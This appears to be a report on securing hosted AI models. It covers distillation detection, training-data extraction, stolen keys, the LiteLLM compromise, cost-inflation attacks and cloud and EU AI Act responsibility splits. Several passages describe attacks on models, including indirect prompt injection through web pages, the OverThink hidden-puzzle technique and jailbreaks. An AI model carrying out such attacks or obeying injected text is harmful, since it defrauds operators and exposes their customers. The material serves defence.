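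The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar measures, such as watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions whose usage looks like that of a whole company. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, because attackers spread requests across all three so that none of them sees the full pattern. A cloud company that hosts another firm's model therefore has to take part in this comparison.

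Their remaining, riskier recommendation is that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on those answers learns less. If a provider suspects the wrong account, an honest operator gets worse answers and no explanation. An operator that sees an unexplained drop in quality should ask its provider whether a safeguard is responsible.

Operators can do little else about distillation, but they can avoid buying access from unofficial resellers. These resellers break the provider's terms, and a cheap one may put the operator's requests on the same accounts as a distillation campaign. The provider may close those accounts without notice.

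### Training text that the model has memorised

Attackers can also try to recover passages from a model's training data. Models memorise some of this text, and a well-chosen prompt, such as the beginning of a document, can make a model continue it word for word. Early work on GPT-2 recovered exact training examples this way. Zhao and colleagues report that larger models memorise more, and that the average memorisation rate is misleading because rare or oddly formatted text is much more likely to be reproduced. Email addresses and phone numbers are at particular risk.

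The provider controls most of the remedies. It can remove personal details and repeated documents before training, train the model not to recite its training data, and block answers that match long passages of that data. It can also monitor for accounts that send thousands of prompts designed to extract the data. The operator becomes responsible if it fine-tunes a model on its own records. A shop that fine-tunes a model on old customer emails should remove names and addresses first, because any customer might later get the model to repeat them.

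### Recognising a hostile account by its behaviour

A distiller's request can be identical to an honest analyst's, so providers have to judge accounts by their activity over time. Lee built a detector for this purpose but had to train it on synthetic data. Providers don't publish labelled records of attacks, because customers would learn how many attacks succeeded and attackers would learn which signs to hide.

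In Lee's simulation, a distillation account spends its first days behaving like a casual user. It then begins to question the model systematically, and if the platform suspends some of a campaign's accounts, the others can take over their work. The table compares an account at full activity with a legitimate heavy user:

| Typical value | Distillation account | Heavy legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
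| Sessions per day | 4 | 5 |
| Requests per session | 33 | 25 |
| Share of use through the API | 95% | 25% |
| Time between requests | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Variation in that time | 8 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Score from a content filter (higher is worse) | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A safeguard classifier that looks for prohibited text would miss the attack because it can't distinguish the attacker's requests from legitimate ones. Timing and API use are better clues, but they could also make an honest operator look suspicious. A shop's assistant, for example, sends all its requests through the API, and each begins with the same system prompt.

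Lee's detector combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs are request counts, timings, shared devices and network addresses, and a summary of the account's past seven days. The most informative input was the average number of requests over those seven days.

To score a detector like this, researchers vary how suspicious a session must look before it triggers an alarm. At each setting they measure precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of hostile sessions caught. They then plot precision against recall and use the area under the curve as the score. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of sessions that are hostile, which is 0.03 here.

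The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, which Lee knows because he wrote the simulation, but only 0.313 against the labels that a real security team would have. A real team's labels come mostly from account suspensions, which leave out attackers who were never caught, include some innocent customers and often come late. In the simulation, only 10% of distillation sessions ever receive a label, after a median delay of about 90 days. If the detector flags an attacker whom the team missed, the correct alarm is scored as a mistake. The detector scored 0.609 against labels confirmed by investigators, because these contained no errors but were still late and incomplete.

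A provider that judged detectors by its suspension records could therefore reject a good one, so it needs a smaller set of cases that people have investigated carefully. However, the 0.993 does not establish how well the detector would perform on real traffic. Lee wrote many of the patterns it found into the simulation, and he does not settle how far the result is circular. His simulated distillation campaigns also average about 12 accounts, while Anthropic describes networks of thousands.

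Identifying an attack's type is harder than detecting the attack, but providers need to do it because different teams handle stolen keys and distillation. When Lee's system chose the most likely label, it almost never chose distillation, since 98% of sessions were harmless. Its score for distillation, which combines precision and recall, was 0.00. Lee then required the system to be 95% certain before calling a session harmless, and gave each attack type its own threshold. These changes raised the score for distillation to 0.65 and for jailbreaks from 0.01 to 0.83, but lowered the score for flooding attacks from 0.62 to 0.51.

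### Why most alarms can be false

As with Claude's self-assessments, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million sessions, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

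If q is the share of sessions that are hostile, D the share of those that the detector catches and F the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then

precision = qD ÷ (qD + (1 − q)F).

With D at 99% and F at 1%, precision depends heavily on q:

| Hostile sessions | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 3.2% (Lee's test data) | 77% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Nobody outside the providers knows which row of the table is realistic. Lee assumes that between 0.01% and 5% of requests to a platform are hostile, a range that includes every row.

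A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Another detector of the same accuracy, run on the 10,098 flagged sessions above, would keep 98 of the hostile ones and about 100 of the harmless ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be right. But two detectors that use the same request counts will often be wrong about the same customers, so evidence of another kind, such as a payment card shared by 50 accounts, is more useful.

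The provider's response should match how certain it is of abuse. After one alarm, it can slow the account down or ask for proof of identity, which briefly delays an honest customer. Closing a shop's account on the same evidence would cut off all its customers, so a person should review the case first. The shop can make a mistake less likely by labelling its end users and giving the provider a contact who answers quickly.

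### Stolen keys

An API key works for anyone who has it. Thieves use stolen keys to run models without paying, or sell the access to others, a practice known as LLMjacking. Pillar Security, which studied this with decoy servers, found sellers advertising on Telegram and Discord. Lee cites the firm's finding of about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days, with as little as nine minutes between a credential's exposure and its first misuse. That is too short for a person to notice the leak and replace the key, so limits have to be in place beforehand.

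Many keys leak because developers put them inside software they distribute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and automatically searched the code for keys and passwords. If the furniture shop has a mobile app, the app should send the customer's question to the shop's server, and only the server should hold the key. Hiding the key inside the app doesn't protect it, because the attacker has the whole app, including whatever the app uses to find the key.

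An operator can also lose a key through someone else's mistake. In another case in the same report, criminals stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and looked for ways into another company. The owner of such a key may have to explain to its provider, or to the police, why attacks came from its account. Operators should therefore keep a list of the suppliers that hold their keys and give each supplier a separate one. They can then cancel one supplier's key without interrupting the others, and can tell from a key's usage which supplier leaked it.

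Providers can scan public code for keys in their own format and cancel any they find. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub also scan for keys and alert the companies that issued them. Scanning public code doesn't find keys stolen from private servers. Those have to be detected through changes in use, such as traffic from a new country or from a shop's account in the middle of the night.

### The LiteLLM compromise

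A gateway stores a key for each model provider it uses, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers inserted a credential-stealing program into releases of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, and Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. Lee reports that the program stole keys for Amazon's cloud and GitHub, which gave the attackers access to AI systems.

Even if the model providers' own systems were perfectly secure, they could still receive requests from the thieves with valid keys, so the operator has to protect the keys. It can fix the exact version of each software package it uses, test new releases on a machine that holds no real keys, and wait some days before installing releases that don't contain urgent repairs, though waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer. After a theft like this one, the operator has to update the gateway and also replace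 every key that the infected program could have read, including those for databases and cloud storage.

### Requests that cost far more than they should

Operators usually pay by the token, including the tokens a reasoning model writes before answering, so an attacker can raise their costs by making the model write more. The simplest method is to send many long requests. Lee's synthetic data includes a flooding session of 382 requests, sent about half a second apart.

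In OverThink, an attack that researchers published in 2025, the attacker only has to hide a difficult puzzle in a document that the model will read, such as a web page. When a customer asks about the page, the model works through the puzzle in its reasoning and then answers the question correctly. Unlike most prompt injections, the attack succeeds without changing the answer, so the customer notices only a delay. A filter for prohibited content doesn't catch it because the puzzle is harmless.

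Suppose a question about a lamp normally takes 500 reasoning tokens, and a puzzle on the lamp maker's page raises this to 20,000. At $10 per million tokens, the reasoning then costs 20 cents instead of half a cent, and a thousand such questions cost $200 instead of $5. If the shop limits reasoning to 2,000 tokens per question, the thousand questions cost at most $20. A model that reaches the limit may return no answer, so the shop's software should then retry without the web page or pass the customer to a person.

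The operator should also cap the number of steps and the total cost of each agent task, because one request can set off many calls to the model. If an injected instruction makes an agent search the same site repeatedly, each call stays below the token limit while total token use keeps growing.

### Why both sides need limits

An operator's limits exist in its own software, and a thief with the key doesn't use that software. The provider's limits do apply to the thief, but they usually treat the shop as one customer. Each side therefore covers a case that the other can't:

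| Control | Who runs it | What it limits | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit on the account | Provider or host | Speed of a flood or of a stolen key's use | One customer using up the whole shop's allowance |
| Spending cap on the account | Provider or host enforces it; operator chooses the amount | Total loss from any cause | Loss of service once the cap is reached |
| Scanning for leaked keys | Provider and code-hosting sites | Use of keys found in public code | Theft from private systems |
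| Key storage and replacement | Operator | Chance of theft, and how long a stolen key works | Theft from a supplier that holds the same key |
| Quota per user | Operator | Cost and disruption from one customer | Anyone using the key directly |
| Limits on output and steps | Operator sets them; host enforces the output limit | Cost of one request or task | Many separate requests |

Suppose the provider allows the shop 600 requests a minute. One customer with a simple script can use them all, and everyone else then gets an error message. If the shop limits each login to ten requests a minute, it would take 60 logins to use them all. Visitors who haven't logged in need a stricter quota, because they can start a new session whenever they reach the limit.

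If the shop normally spends $40 a day and sets a daily cap of $100, a thief who uses its key for three weeks can cost it no more than $2,100. But the thief can also reach the cap each morning and leave the assistant out of service for the rest of the day. An alert at $60 gives the shop time to replace the key before spending reaches the cap. The shop should also check that its provider's cap stops requests, since a setting that only sends an email at $100 doesn't limit the loss. It can put its test software on a separate account or project with a much lower cap, so that if a developer leaks a test key, a thief can't use up the budget that serves customers.

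## What the published shared-responsibility documents assign to whom

Cloud companies divided security work with their customers long before they hosted language models. If a furniture shop rents a server for its website, the cloud company guards the building and maintains the hardware, while the shop chooses its passwords and updates its software. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls the cloud company's share security "of" the cloud and the customer's share security "in" the cloud. *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* applies the same division to Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. The customer's share is largest for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which provides only machines, storage and networks. It is smaller for platform as a service (PaaS), where the cloud company also runs the model, and smallest for software as a service (SaaS), which is a finished application.

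A hosted model often involves three parties rather than just a model provider and an application operator, because the company that trained the model may be neither the cloud company nor the customer. The published documents differ most in how they treat the company that trained the model.

### What the cloud companies publish

AWS's *Prompt injection security* assigns the prevention of prompt injection to the customer, while AWS secures the data centres, the network and the Bedrock service. AWS compares this with its databases, where it supplies a secure database engine and customers prevent SQL injection in their own code. The comparison is weak because, as the NCSC noted, language models have no equivalent of a parameterised query.

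Some of AWS's advice has the same weakness. Removing special characters from the input does not stop a refund request written in ordinary English on a supplier's web page. Least privilege, which AWS also recommends, is much more useful. AWS offers a filter called a guardrail, but the customer has to attach it. For agents, customers can also turn on a step in which a model checks whether the user's message is safe, but this is a poor defence against text the agent reads later.

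AWS mentions the company that trained the model only as a source of further documentation. But training affects how often injections work. An operator could follow all of AWS's advice and still change its risk about fifteenfold by choosing a different model, based on the single-attempt rates given earlier for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Microsoft sorts the work into three layers:

- The AI platform runs the model. It needs a safety system that filters harmful inputs, including jailbreaks, and harmful outputs.
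- The AI application builds the prompt and connects the model to data and plugins. It needs its own safety system to inspect the prompt's content and what passes through those connections.
- AI usage covers the people who use the application. It needs access controls, acceptable-use policies and staff training.

Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. Microsoft therefore builds platform filters into its hosted OpenAI service, while a company that builds its own assistant on that service has to protect the application layer. Microsoft's text doesn't mention prompt injection, but an operator would look for injected text in the prompt and the plugins, which are part of the application layer. So Microsoft and AWS both assign most of the work of defending against indirect injection to the operator.

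Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished applications such as its own Copilot products, because these leave the customer with the least to secure. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, and customers who do less of the security work also have less control over it, as EchoLeak showed.

Google Cloud's shared-responsibility page for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is general enough to describe almost any cloud service. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform and keeps them compliant with the law. Customers manage access, secure and test their applications, update their software images and watch for incidents. The page doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreaks, so its only guidance for an operator worried about a hostile web page is that customers are responsible for their own applications.

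The paper by Curry and Beanish is more useful because it splits each security control into "What we do" and "What you should consider". For example, Google encrypts models and data by default to protect them from unauthorised access, and the customer decides who gets access and whether to add confidential computing. The second list is weaker than a set of duties, because the paper describes it as optional tools that customers should put in place. An operator still has to work out which ones its application needs.

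### Five layers and one accountable party

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) gives the model provider its own duties. The governing board of the Coalition, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The Coalition (2026) names Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors, so some of the companies that helped write these duties also have to carry them out.

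The framework extends three-layer models like Microsoft's to five layers. In the table, an "agentic provider" is a company that supplies software for building and running agents.

| Layer | What it covers | Who is accountable | Example for the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Laws, policies, staff training | Organisation using the system | Deciding whether the assistant may pay refunds |
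| Information | Data and who may use it | Organisation and model provider | Marking order records as private |
| Application | Software around the model, including agents | Application developer and agentic provider | Checking each refund against the login |
| Platform | Servers, APIs and model serving | Platform and model provider | Keeping different customers' requests apart |
| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | Training the model to ignore injected instructions |

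The Coalition for Secure AI's main rule is that each component within a layer should have exactly one accountable party. The rule applies to components because three of the five layers have two accountable parties. The responsible party does the work, and the accountable party answers for whether it gets done. For an application's safety systems, for example, the developer is accountable, the organisation using the application is responsible, and the other parties give support.

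The rule is meant to stop a familiar argument in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer and the application team blames the model. It works best where the accountable party also controls the component, which isn't always the case. For example, the framework makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning even when an application developer does it. This is reasonable if the provider runs the fine-tuning service and can reject harmful training data. But if the developer has downloaded the weights, the provider may never learn that the fine-tuning happened.

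### A chatbot that leaks personal data

The Coalition for Secure AI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection that gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties are accountable:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform answers for protections such as keeping customers' processes separate, which limit how far the damage can spread.
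- The application developer answers for guardrails, input checks and controls on data access.
- The organisation using the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may read and having a plan for incidents.

The rule still holds because each party is responsible for a different component. The Coalition asks which layers' controls failed and who has to fix each one, rather than whose fault the leak is.

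Dividing responsibility among the platform, model provider, developer and organisation helps when people are trying to stop a leak. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant gives a stranger a customer's phone number. The platform can show that its separation held, since the number came from the shop's own database, and be ruled out of the investigation. The model provider can add the attack to its training, which makes it less likely to work again. The developer can filter the records by login before the model sees them, which would have stopped this leak however the attacker had worded the injection. The organisation can decide that the assistant doesn't need phone numbers.

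The example is less helpful for deciding who was at fault. Every model is susceptible to injection to some degree, so the provider's component "fails" in every successful attack, whether the model obeys one injection in ten or one in ten thousand. The framework sets no acceptable rate, so a provider that published an accurate failure rate could argue that it had done its duty, and a customer could still object that the rate was too high.

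The developer's and the organisation's duties also overlap. If the organisation never decided what the chatbot could read, the developer can argue that there was no rule to enforce, and the organisation can reply that a competent developer would have asked. The furniture shop avoids this dispute only because it built its own assistant and so holds both roles.

The rule therefore determines who should repair each component, but mostly leaves open who should bear the loss. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges this limit and leaves consequences to regulation, contracts and company policy, but it does list the evidence a customer should ask for. A model provider should supply at least a model card (a document describing the model's intended use and limits) and the results of adversarial testing. A cloud company should supply an independent security audit, a summary of its penetration tests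 and a commitment on how quickly it handles incidents. A shop can ask for these before signing a contract, which is more useful than looking for an accountable party after a leak.

### Who answers for each kind of prompt

The Coalition for Secure AI also divides accountability by the kind of text that reaches the model, which shows how the split changes with the form of delivery. "Customer" here means the organisation that buys the cloud service, such as the furniture shop, not the person asking about a lamp.

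| Text | Model on rented machines (IaaS) | Hosted model (PaaS) | Finished application (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for planning, tool calls and multi-step work | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
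| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

Most of the work moves from the customer to the seller as the product becomes more complete. The most important exception for security is retrieved documents, where indirect injections often arrive. For a hosted model (the middle column), the table lists no single accountable party for these documents. A furniture shop that fetches a supplier's page chose the supplier and wrote the code that fetches the page, so in practice the shop should treat the retrieved documents as its own responsibility.

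If the shop writes its own agent loop, there is no agentic provider, so the shop is also responsible for the planning and tool-calling prompts. A model provider can't be responsible for safety prompts on rented machines if the operator has deleted them.

The Coalition's summary matrix for the same forms of delivery contradicts itself on IaaS. It marks the provider's side of every layer "provider-managed" for every form of delivery, but for IaaS it also marks every layer "customer-owned", which it defines as full accountability for the customer. The appendix is clearer. With a hosted model, the customer designs the application and its safety systems, and the platform supplies basic guardrails. With IaaS, the customer also runs the model, the guardrails and the monitoring.

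Views on who should secure finished applications have changed since the first proposals. *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), an early proposal published by the Cloud Security Alliance, left much of the prompt filtering to the customer even for SaaS. The Coalition's later table makes the application developer responsible for retrieved text. EchoLeak supports the later view, because only Microsoft could repair the filters that failed.

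The three cloud categories also don't distinguish between two of the four forms of delivery. Delivery through the model provider's own API and delivery through another company's cloud both count as PaaS, although the second involves an additional company that may run the safeguards.

### Agents that act with less supervision

The Coalition for Secure AI adjusts accountability according to how independently an agent works. Its six-level scale is based on the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

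| Level | What people do | Example for the furniture shop | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carry out every action themselves | The assistant explains the returns policy | End user or organisation |
| L1 | Start each action | An employee tells it to look up one order | End user or organisation |
| L2 | Approve a plan before it runs | An employee approves a refund it has prepared | Application developer |
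| L3 | Watch it work within set limits | It pays refunds below $200 while staff watch | Application developer |
| L4 | Handle exceptions | It pays refunds alone and passes on disputes | Developer and agentic provider |
| L5 | Review its work afterwards | It pays refunds, reorders stock and bargains with suppliers | Developer and agentic provider |

At L1, a person decides each step. At L3, limits written by the developer mostly determine what the system does, so it makes sense for the developer to answer for them. Moving accountability to the developer at L2 is more debatable, because a person still approves each plan. But Anthropic's study of permission requests suggests that approval alone is a weak safeguard, and the developer designs the approval screen.

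The organisation stays accountable at L4 and L5 for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when a person steps in. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of an agent that negotiates supplier contracts for a financial firm. The agentic provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer for the guardrails on what the agent can agree to, and the firm for the business rules behind those guardrails. Organisations should test human override quarterly at L2 and L3, and the agent's off switch monthly or after each deployment at L4 and L5.

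The scale is most useful when one company builds the agent and another uses it. If the furniture shop built its own assistant, the shop is accountable at both L1 and L3. The Coalition for Secure AI has two parties share accountability at the highest levels, where an agent can do the most damage and naming one accountable party would be most valuable. The shift doesn't involve the model provider, although an agent working without supervision depends more on its model's resistance to injection.

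The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (June 2026) takes a simpler position by introducing an "Agent Owner" who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. It also traces accountability when one agent passes work to another. If the shop's agent asked another agent to arrange a delivery, the shop couldn't escape accountability by blaming the second agent.

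The two positions are compatible if one is about who is accountable to the customer and the other is about which supplier has to fix the fault. A customer who loses money needs one organisation to complain to, and the owner is the obvious choice. The owner can then use the Coalition's division to identify the supplier responsible. Making the owner accountable for everything would be harmful if suppliers took it as permission to do less, as the provider does in the model by Laufer and colleagues when only the operator has a duty.

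The Cloud Security Alliance built this agent model on its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with guidance for five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The Cloud Security Alliance defines an orchestrated service provider as a company whose platform integrates and governs models. Only 13 controls are in the model security domain, because the matrix also covers ordinary matters such as data centres and encryption keys. A 320-question questionnaire lets a company assess itself or a supplier. The furniture shop would need the guidance for two roles, because it both builds and uses its assistant.

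### The same attacks, document by document

The table compares what the documents assign for four attacks. "Not named" means the text doesn't mention the attack, and any duty listed after it is the closest one in the text. The last row lists subjects Bregkou named when announcing the matrix. It doesn't show who owns each control, which the matrix records separately.

| Document | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Leaks through a shared cache | Model extraction |
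|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Customer | Not named | Not named; AWS secures the Bedrock service | Not named |
| Microsoft | Not named; whoever builds the application inspects its prompts and plugins | Whoever runs the platform | Not named; whoever runs the platform secures its infrastructure | Not named; whoever runs the platform safeguards the weights |
| Google Cloud | Not named; customer secures its applications | Not named | Not named; Google secures the platform | Not named |
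| Coalition for Secure AI | Four parties, by component | Not named; model provider answers for model safety systems | Not named; platform keeps customers separate | "Model theft", with no owner assigned |
| Bregkou | A dedicated control, AIS-15 | Not named | Not named; "inference security" | Not named; "unauthorized model access" and protection of weights |

All of these documents leave the operator to protect its own application against prompt injection, so its work would be much the same under any of them. They differ in what the operator can expect from others. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework entitles it to ask the model provider about known weaknesses, while AWS's page on prompt injection gives it no basis for complaining about the model. That page applies AWS's general shared-responsibility model for the cloud, and the Coalition notes that AWS had no such model specifically for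 AI in May 2026.

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework doesn't assign an owner to model theft. It comes with sample prompts for having a language model apply the framework, including one for finding the owners of several risks, model theft among them. The omission matters little to most operators, who don't own the model and can't change what its API returns.

The omission of caches is more important. Only the host can separate its customers' caches, so there is little doubt about who should act, but "securing the platform" doesn't tell a customer which accounts share a cache or for how long. That information is in other documents. In *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud promises that cached data for Gemini models stays within one project and is kept for no more than 24 hours. When memory runs out, Google writes some models' cached data to encrypted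 storage, under the same 24-hour limit. Customers can turn off that storage or all caching. Operators can check promises like these, which makes them more useful than a general statement about infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Security model* covers a narrower product, agents whose tools run in a sandbox on the customer's own machines. Anthropic isolates customers from one another and protects the work queue. The customer secures the sandbox and decides which outside addresses it can reach. Anthropic doesn't inspect the sandbox, so a customer that leaves outgoing connections open can't expect Anthropic to notice. In a more general account, Anthropic divides agents into the model, the software that runs it, its tools and its environment, and warns that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a weakness in any of the other three.

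### When one company hosts another's model

When a cloud company hosts another company's model, who looks for misuse depends on both the platform and the model. The cloud companies explain this in their pages on abuse monitoring and privacy, not in their responsibility pages.

| Service | Who runs the model | Who looks for abuse | Text kept for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, with possible human review of flagged text | All of it, for up to 30 days |
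| OpenAI's main commercial models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, automatically | Flagged text, for up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google | Google and Anthropic | All of it, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's main commercial models on Google Cloud | Google | Google and OpenAI | All of it, for up to 30 days |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Includes text that Anthropic's safety systems flag |

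The Bedrock rows come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which also says that AWS doesn't share the retained text with the model's provider. By contrast, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must let Google share their data with Anthropic, because Anthropic requires it.

Microsoft's division of responsibility depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that Anthropic operates Claude there even when it runs on Microsoft's hardware, and Microsoft confirms that Anthropic processes the data and is responsible for the service level. For other models on its serverless service, Microsoft processes the data, doesn't share prompts with the model provider, and screens text if content filtering is on. For the models it calls Azure Direct Models, Microsoft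 also analyses prompts and answers for patterns of misuse, and some large customers can apply to change this monitoring.

Operators can't always tell from the cloud's name which arrangement they have. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools* describes a service that customers access through their AWS accounts but that Anthropic operates outside AWS's boundary. Claude on Bedrock runs inside that boundary. A furniture shop that chooses the wrong service could send its customers' messages to a company that its privacy notice doesn't mention.

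These arrangements also change quickly. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described an automated process with no human review and no stored prompts. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Bedrock doesn't store customers' inputs or outputs, but this isn't true of Fable 5.1. Operators with confidential data should check the rules for the exact model they use, and check again when they upgrade.

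On Google's platform, the operator must agree to the monitoring first. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* lets Google store prompts and answers outside the customer's account and have authorised staff review them when necessary. Google must give 30 days' notice before extending these terms to a model or feature that is already generally available. Any employee with the right permission can accept the terms for the whole organisation, so Google Cloud suggests that administrators restrict that permission. Ordinary partner models have lighter rules, and prompt logging is off by default.

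Exemptions don't carry over between platforms either. According to Google Cloud, a company that has OpenAI's permission to use its API without data retention needs separate approval to do so with the same models on Google's platform. Google's account team submits the request, and OpenAI decides whether to approve it.

Keeping prompts from the model provider protects privacy but makes it harder to detect a distillation campaign spread over several platforms. If Anthropic can't read the text from Bedrock, AWS has to recognise the Bedrock part of the campaign on its own, or the two companies have to compare other evidence, such as payment details. The earlier version of AWS's page allowed AWS to share classifier statistics with model providers, which would help without revealing prompts.

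These pages mainly cover detecting abuse in stored text, with less detail on who tunes the classifiers that block an answer while the model is writing it. AWS says that the model's own safeguards, its provider's usage policy and AWS's abuse detection all apply on Bedrock. It also says such safeguards can't distinguish a criminal from a police analyst reviewing threats. An analyst whose work keeps triggering blocks first has to find out which company's safeguard is responsible, because the other company may be unable to change it.

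Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the service in which customers review flagged conversations themselves, should make Claude's monitoring more uniform, since Anthropic promises equivalent controls on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The automated monitoring checks for misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic designed the service with large banks and other companies that have security teams and strict rules about who may read their data. At a company without a security team, the alerts could go unread.

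## What law, contracts and vulnerability programmes add to the split

Legislation sets penalties for neglected responsibilities, and the contract an operator accepts when it opens an account can do the same. None of the shared-responsibility documents does. AI companies also publish rules on which reported faults they treat as vulnerabilities, and a weakness outside those rules may have nobody working on it.

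### Who counts as a provider under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on "providers" and "deployers", and it uses "provider" more broadly than the AI industry does. A provider is whoever puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the market, or into service, under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A company that builds an application on a hosted model is therefore usually the provider of the resulting system (the "system provider") and may also be its deployer.

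The most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), lists systems used in employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. That list covers a recruiter's system for scoring CVs but not a furniture shop's returns assistant.

According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, their defences must deal with poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality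 and flaws in the model.

The article doesn't name prompt injection, but a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV is trying to alter the system's output. Jailbreaks fit less clearly, because an employee of the recruiter has a login and may not count as an unauthorised third party when she types one.

Article 15 also sets no acceptable failure rate, so "appropriate" could mean one successful injection in twenty or one in a thousand. Article 13 partly makes up for this by requiring the system provider's instructions to state the level of cybersecurity it has tested and any known circumstances that could lower it. A recruiter that buys a CV-scoring system can therefore ask for a test result, which none of the cloud companies promises on its responsibility page.

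The recruiter has its own duties as the deployer. It must follow the system's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the system provider and the authorities.

None of these rules for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because the technical standards were late:

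| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| EU AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

A high-risk system placed on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing an application's hosted model might count as such a change, so a system provider should take legal advice before relying on the exemption.

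### What the model provider owes the company that builds on it

A system provider can't show that its CV scorer resists injection without knowing something about the model. Article 25 therefore requires it to have a written agreement with the model's supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the system provider needs to comply. The exemption for free, open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models.

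Article 25 also deals with companies that change what a product is for. If an employer buys a general office assistant and starts using it to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider must supply documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. However, Osborne Clarke's text exempts the original provider from giving this help if it has clearly specified that its product is not to become a high-risk system. One sentence in the product's terms could therefore leave the employer with all the provider's duties but no right to the evidence it needs to meet them.

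The July amendment made breaches of these two parts of Article 25 punishable by fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The two parts, like the rest of the high-risk rules, don't apply before December 2027.

The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Article 53 requires model providers to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must test their models against attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the machines that hold them.

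Article 55 is aimed at large-scale harm, so it gives a provider a legal reason to stop jailbreaks that produce weapons instructions and to prevent theft of the weights. It gives much less reason to stop hidden text on a supplier's page from triggering a refund. For that risk, an operator has only the documentation it receives under Article 53, whose description of limitations need not include a success rate against adaptive attackers.

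Different authorities also supervise model providers and application operators. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and applications whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities supervise most other applications. A prompt injection that passes through a hosted model into a recruiter's software could therefore involve two regulators, each with power over only one of the companies.

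### A legal duty to resist circumvention

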